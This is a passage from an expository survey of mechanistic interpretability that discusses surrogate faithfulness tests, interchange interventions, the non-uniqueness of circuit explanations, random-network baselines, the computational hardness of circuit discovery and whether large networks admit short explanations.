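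Even a search of the original network can miss a mechanism if the search uses only familiar inputs. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to judge strings of round brackets. The networks could succeed in training either by counting the brackets or by checking that they nest properly. All 270 were at least 99 per cent accurate on familiar strings, but they disagreed on strings such as "())(", which has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but does not nest properly. Some accepted these strings and others rejected them. A few judged unfamiliar strings by their first bracket alone. They could not have been using this rule on familiar strings, because they would have made many more mistakes.

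Li and colleagues then forced every attention head to spread its attention evenly. This lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 per cent on average but had large effects on unfamiliar ones. A researcher who tested only familiar strings would have concluded that the attention patterns hardly mattered.

The patterns were still informative, because networks with heads that tracked nesting errors on familiar strings usually applied the nesting rule to unfamiliar ones. But some of these heads worked against the rule, since removing their patterns made the networks follow it more often. So an internal feature of a network can help predict its behaviour on new inputs even when the obvious explanation of that feature is wrong.

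### Disturbing both models in the same way

If the same disturbance affects the network and the surrogate differently, the surrogate does not accurately represent how the network responds near that input. Comparing their responses to disturbances can reveal faults even when their original outputs match, such as the feature in Olah's transcoder that memorised one repeated list.

Shabalin and Piotrowski found the weak match between Jacobians in several transcoders. They tested six, for Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, and in the late layers all six scored 0.1 to 0.2 lower in cosine similarity than a selection of the layer's own neurons.

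Passing the test near familiar inputs is little evidence that a surrogate will match the network further away. At (5, 2), the rule y = x₁ responds to any small change in the inputs exactly as the network does, because both outputs change with x₁ and not with x₂, but the rule fails at (2, 5).

### Swapping internal states between inputs

An interchange intervention tests whether a part of the surrogate plays the same role as a part of the network. Researchers run a model on two inputs, a base and a source. They then run the base again, but with one internal state replaced by its value from the source. They do the same to the corresponding part of the other model and compare the outputs. If the state is a direction q of length 1 in the network's activity h, the swap is

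h′ = h_base + (q · h_source − q · h_base) q,

which changes the activity along q and leaves the rest alone. Mueller and colleagues' test of whether a model carries the one was a swap of this kind.

Suppose a surrogate finds the larger of two numbers by adding half the gap between them to half their sum, and someone proposes that its half-gap corresponds to the neuron in the larger-of-two-numbers network. Take (5, 2) as the base and (9, 4) as the source, and in each model replace the value computed on the base with the value computed on the source. The neuron's value on the source is 5, so the network outputs 5 + 2 = 7. The surrogate's half-gap on the source is 2.5, so the surrogate outputs 3.5 + 2.5 = 6. This mismatch refutes the proposed correspondence, because *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) defines a true match as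 one that holds for every input and every intervention.

Agreement is harder to interpret. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) explains that swaps cover only internal states that actual inputs produce. This avoids the artificial states that ablation can create, but if none of the chosen inputs activates a deception circuit, the swaps never include its active state. Barez and colleagues suggest using swaps to train surrogates as well as to test them, as *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) does to give a network a chosen causal structure. That might produce better surrogates, but the training would still leave out the active states of circuits that the chosen inputs don't activate.

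### Testing on deliberately shifted data

Researchers can also compare the surrogate's outputs with the network's on inputs that differ from the fitting data in a chosen way, such as deeper nesting or another language. A clear failure rules out using the surrogate for that kind of input. However, Rai and colleagues found that the measured faithfulness of the same circuit on the same kind of sequence-completion data could vary by 2.8 to 7.5 percentage points just from resampling, so a smaller drop on shifted data could be noise. A surrogate that passes several such tests may still fail on a kind of input that nobody tested.

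Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, check each new input as it arrives. They start from a short algorithm that describes how Llama 3 8B solves a task on familiar inputs. For sentences about Mary, John and a drink, the algorithm has an internal variable for whether the answer is the first or the second name. They copy this variable's state from a new sentence into familiar sentences that the model completes correctly. If the state means "first", the model should give the first name in each familiar sentence. If it often fails to, the model is probably not using the known mechanism on the new sentence, and its answer there is suspect.

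When the names came from another language, the model's accuracy fell from 98 to 83 per cent. The swaps separated its right answers from its wrong ones almost perfectly, scoring 0.997 on the same scale as the harmful-intent probes, while the model's own confidence scored 0.767. The swaps gave the best predictions for eight of ten such changes across five tasks. Their advantage was smaller where the researchers knew less about the mechanism. On multiple-choice exam questions with distracting text added, the swaps scored 0.81 and the model's confidence 0.77.

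## Whether a short and unique description of a network exists

Swapping a network's internal states tests one proposed mechanism at a time. Passing the test would be stronger evidence for that mechanism if no other mechanism could also pass. In very small networks, researchers can check this by testing every candidate.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. They tried two approaches that researchers use to explain networks. One is to find a circuit and then work out what its neurons compute. The other is to start with an algorithm and look for its intermediate values in the network.

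They first ran every possible circuit on its own, and 85 gave the right answer every time. For each of these, they listed the ways to read its neurons as logic gates and found 536 on average, or 45,543 in total.

A made-up network shows how one circuit can have two readings:

p = ReLU(a + b)

q = ReLU(1.5(a + b) − 1)

y = 2p − 2q

| Inputs a and b | p | q | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
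| 0 and 1, or 1 and 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

We read a neuron as a gate by choosing a cut-off and counting any value above it as true. With cut-offs of 0.5 for p and 1 for q, p means "a or b", q means "a and b", and y is true when p is true and q is false. With cut-offs of 1.5 for p and 0.25 for q, p means "a and b", q means "a or b", and y is true when q is true and p is false. Both readings fit every number in the table.

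A swap can rule out the second reading. On the input (1, 1), we replace p with its value from (0, 1), which is 1. The output becomes 2 − 4 = −2, which still counts as false. We would expect this if p means "a or b", because "a or b" is true for both inputs. If p meant "a and b", the swap would have changed it from true to false and made the output true.

In the trained network, however, more than one explanation passed every swap. There are 56 ways to build XOR from at most three levels of simple gates. Méloux and colleagues tested only two of them, and both passed. They found 159 ways to place the two algorithms in the network.

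They then trained networks of different sizes on various logic gates. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started with algorithms. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one placement of an algorithm, and none had exactly one reading of a circuit. Networks that learned several gates at once had fewer explanations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity.

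These counts make the disagreement look larger than it is. A small circuit and a larger one that contains it count separately, because circuits did not have to be as small as possible. Two inputs that are each 0 or 1 also give only four cases, apart from some added noise, and so can rule out few explanations. But preferring the smallest circuits still left more than one explanation. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the researchers could search only the last few layers, and these had 3,209 valid circuits.

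Méloux and colleagues point out that several explanations may be acceptable if people only want to predict or control a network. For example, physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different quantities but make the same predictions. The choice between explanations matters more when they predict different effects for a change that nobody has tried.

### Translations that do the work themselves

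The swaps described so far replace activity in a neuron or along a direction. This assumes that the network stores each intermediate value there, which may not be true. A more general method applies a reversible function to the activations, swaps a few of the resulting numbers, and then applies the inverse function.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this generality can make the test worthless. If the translation can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm for a task matches any network that does the task, under fairly mild conditions. The main ones are that different inputs produce different activations in every layer, and that every layer has, for each possible output, some activations that lead to it.

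Roughly, a complicated enough translation can recover the original inputs from the activations. It can then compute what the algorithm would output after the swap, and produce activations that make the network give the same output. The translation carries out the algorithm's steps, so the network need not contain them.

This also happens in practice. Sutter and colleagues took Pythia language models with random weights, which cannot identify indirect objects, and trained another network to do the translation. After the swaps, the models gave the answer the algorithm predicted 100 per cent of the time. The theorem does not cover this case, because it assumes the network can do the task.

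Linear translations, which can only rotate or reflect the activations, gave more sensible results. For a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, their success rose roughly as the model learned the task. Sutter and colleagues see this as an intuitive reason to prefer linear translations, but say they cannot justify the preference formally. Linear translations sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, so they may have learned part of the task too.

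New data can expose some false matches, but only if they differ enough from the training data. The translation did well on new sentences with names from its training data, but its success rate was low when the sentences contained only new names.

### When two explanations count as the same

If many explanations fit each network, finding different explanations for two networks does not show that the networks work differently. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) respond to both sets of results by defining two explanations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. This definition depends on a chosen level of detail, which was also at issue in the dispute over the clock and pizza algorithms.

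They use the definition to test whether two networks share an explanation, without having to find it:

1. Make variants of each network by changing parts that do not matter for the task. The variants should have the same explanation as the original.
2. Measure how different two networks are by how badly a linear formula converts the activations of one into those of the other.
3. Find the share of comparisons, f, in which a variant is closer to another variant of the same network than to the other network.
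4. Calculate the score 1 − |2f − 1|.

If the two networks share an explanation, a variant should be closer to its own kind only half the time, which gives a score of 1. If it is always closer to its own kind, the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva tried this on six hand-designed transformers that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, and two detect repeated numbers by counting. With 100 variants of each design, the score averaged 0.43 among the sorting designs and 0.01 between sorting and counting designs. The method therefore distinguished the two approaches and also detected differences among the sorting designs.

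Sun and Toneva then applied it to the indirect-object task, for which earlier researchers had found different circuits in the GPT-2 and Pythia families. The scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. They hope that such comparisons will let researchers study a small model and apply the explanation to a larger one. In their tests, the Pythia model with 160 million parameters matched the one with 2.8 billion.

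The method does not avoid the uniqueness problem entirely. Sun and Toneva made variants of the language models by changing the parts outside a circuit that others had already identified. If several circuits fit equally well, as in the XOR network, some of these changes may alter the real mechanism. Researchers also still have to decide which translations are reasonable, because if any translation is allowed, every network implements every explanation of the task and the definition becomes useless.

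### Explanations of random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard software reported areas of the brain whose activity predicted the emotions in the pictures, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, 1,000 independent comparisons produce about 50 false positives.

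*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem, since several of its methods find plausible explanations in networks with random weights. The paper treats every explanation as a surrogate that answers certain questions about a network. Researchers choose which questions matter, what form the surrogate may take, and how to measure its errors. The best explanation e is the one with the smallest

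L(e) = average of D(network's answer, e's answer),

where the average is over the chosen questions and D measures the error. If several surrogates tie for the smallest L, the evidence cannot single out one of them.

The paper's example is a network that copies its input X to two neurons, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. We can compare the network with three circuits, each of which sets any neuron it leaves out to 0:

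| | X = 0 | X = 1 | X = 0, A forced to 1 | X = 0, B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three circuits match the network perfectly on ordinary inputs. Preferring the smallest circuit does not settle the choice, because A and B are interchangeable. Forcing each neuron to 1 rules out every circuit except the one with both A and B. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the candidates. The name movers and their backups in GPT-2 small posed the same problem.

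For false positives, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends running the same analysis on many random versions of the network. If b of B random networks score at least as well as the trained one, then

p = (1 + b)/(B + 1).

A small p-value means the result would be unlikely if the network had learned nothing. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so a comparison this small can reach the usual threshold of 0.05.

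The paper tried this with probes. In BERT, probes at every layer could tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance, but the results were not statistically distinguishable at any layer from those for 100 random versions of BERT. Probes for parts of speech did better on BERT than on the random versions only in the middle layers. A probe for the location of named places did well on Pythia's word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words before the first layer. By the end of the network, the trained layers gave better results than random ones, but much of the location information was already in the embeddings.

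Much of the information about sentiment and grammar is in the words themselves, and random layers pass some of it on, so these results do not mean that BERT ignores either. Comparing the trained network with a random one shows how much the trained layers add. Researchers can also randomise only some layers, or use a network from partway through training, to find out where the information comes from.

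Sparse autoencoders have the same problem. The paper cites a 2025 study by Heap and colleagues, who found apparently interpretable features in transformers with random weights. A feature that responds to Polish surnames may therefore reflect a pattern in the text rather than something the network learned. When people rate features as readable, as Kim and colleagues' participants did, their ratings are little evidence about the network unless features from a random network are rated lower. This objection applies less to interventions that change a correct answer into another sensible one, such as "Austin" into "Sacramento", because a random network has no correct answers to change.

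The paper acknowledges that a comparison with random networks is only a first check. The XOR network had thousands of explanations even though it had learned its task.

### The cost of finding a circuit

Méloux and colleagues could try every circuit only because their networks were tiny. A network with 100 hidden neurons has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, subsets of hidden neurons. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied whether any method could avoid exhaustive search in plain networks without attention.

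They proved that many common versions of the problem are intractable. One version is to find a circuit below a given size that reproduces the network's output on a single input. This is NP-complete, meaning that a proposed answer is quick to check, but a fast method for finding one in every case could also be used to solve a large family of hard problems quickly. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists. Finding a small set of neurons whose removal changes the output is also NP-complete.

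Finding a circuit that matches the network on every possible input is even harder, because just checking a proposed circuit can require going through all the inputs. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why simplified models can match a network on one dataset and fail on another, as those of Friedman and colleagues did. The problem remains hard even if the network is shallower or the circuit only has to be close to the smallest.

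An easier goal is to find a circuit that works and one neuron whose removal breaks it. We can do this by deleting neurons from the full network one at a time, in any order. The full network gives the right output and an empty one usually does not, in which case some deletion must be the first to break it. The circuit just before that deletion and the neuron deleted next meet the goal, and with 100 neurons we need at most 100 steps to find them. But the circuit may contain many neurons that do nothing useful.

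Common automatic methods work in much the same way, deleting parts of the network whose removal makes little difference. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that this is why they find interesting circuits but often fail to find the smallest circuit or one that works on all inputs.

The proofs are about the worst case. They typically encode a known hard problem in a network's weights, so that finding the circuit would solve the problem. Like the MD5 network, such networks might never arise from ordinary training. Programs for solving logic puzzles often handle large NP-complete problems well, because the problems that arise in practice tend to be easier than the worst ones. Adolfi and colleagues suggest using these programs to look for circuits.

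They studied the worst case because too little is known about trained networks to say what a typical one is like. They accept that trained networks may have helpful structure, such as many circuits for the same behaviour, but think the evidence so far is against it. Automatic methods often disagree or find unfaithful circuits. This evidence is not decisive, because the methods may have faults unrelated to the difficulty of the problem.

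### Whether a huge network has an account short enough to grasp

A short description could exist and still be hard to find. Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that large models have one. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), they point out that an advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can hold in mind might be a paragraph of less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, developers could presumably replace the model with something far smaller.

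A simple count supports Hendrycks and Hiscott. A one-kilobyte paragraph contains about 8,000 bits, so there are at most 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ such paragraphs. A terabyte of weights can take about 2 to the power of 8 trillion forms, so almost none of these could have a paragraph of its own. However, trained networks are not random collections of weights, and many different sets of weights compute the same function. A single sentence describes the huge MD5 network to anyone who knows MD5. This example is also consistent with Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument, because a short ordinary program can replace that network.

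Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that simplification loses the rare cases that no simple rule gets right. A large model may need much of its size to handle these cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They recommend studying patterns of activity across many neurons instead, as meteorologists study weather without following every molecule.

Their argument is strongest against a complete one-paragraph account. It is weaker against a long account that people or programs can consult one part at a time, or against a short account of one behaviour. Gao and colleagues' bracket circuit left most of the model unexplained, but it let them predict errors on long lists.

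The opposite view is that networks can generalise only because they have found patterns, and patterns make short descriptions possible. For example, an equation and a starting position can replace a long record of a pendulum's movements. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) develop this view in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They argue that a network that does well on new data has captured some of the structure of the world, and that its internal steps already contain an explanation of its outputs, which researchers have to extract.

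"A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability" proposes the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, its central conjecture, which states that people can understand the algorithms that networks learn when they generalise. The paper argues that mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if this conjecture is true.

A network can be compressible without being understandable. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that a zip file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand. A model may also compress a vast amount of text and still need a terabyte. A network that generalises has found a description shorter than its data, but that description may still be too long for a person to understand.

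Short laws may still exist for some properties of networks. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* compares a complete description of a network to a map as large as the world, and argues instead for a theory of overall quantities, such as how a network's average performance changes with its size. Such laws could be accurate, but they would not explain why a particular network gives a particular answer.

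### A puzzle solved without its rule

A network can generalise without learning the intended rule, as a puzzle set by the researcher Stephen Casper shows. He trained a one-layer transformer to label pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 112 as 0 or 1, using a secret rule. The trained network labelled 98.6 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs correctly. Solvers had to find the rule and explain how the network worked.

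Two researchers found that the attention layer did little that mattered. When they fixed its attention patterns at their averages, the network still gave the same label for 92.9 per cent of pairs. The simplified network did something close to the following. For a pair (x, y), it answers 1 if

u(x) + v(y) > s and r(x) + t(y) > m,

where u, v, r and t are lists with one value for each number, and s and m are fixed thresholds. This matched the simplified network on 97.9 per cent of pairs. The researchers also tested the idea on the full network by replacing everything that it treats as irrelevant with values from other pairs. Accuracy fell only from 98.6 to 94.1 per cent.

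The solvers recognised no formula in the lists. The two conditions outline the regions labelled 1 when plotted with x on one axis and y on the other. The solvers concluded that the network had memorised these shapes in compressed form and filled in the pairs it had not seen. They argued that nobody could recover the secret rule from the weights, because the network had never learned it.

Whether this counts as a short description depends on the standard. Two conditions joined by "and" are easy to understand, but the description also needs four lists of 114 numbers. This makes it far shorter than a table of 12,769 answers but far longer than a one-line rule. Under ARC's surprise accounting, the extra numbers would be acceptable if training had done enough optimisation to select them, though a person would still have to look them up.

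Casper accepted the solution, but thought it was evidence against the hope that networks generally contain neat programs like the one Nanda and colleagues found for addition. He also noted that understanding a network may teach people little about the problem it solves. This troubled the solvers less, because they had set out to explain the network and did not expect the secret rule to help them predict the network's behaviour better.
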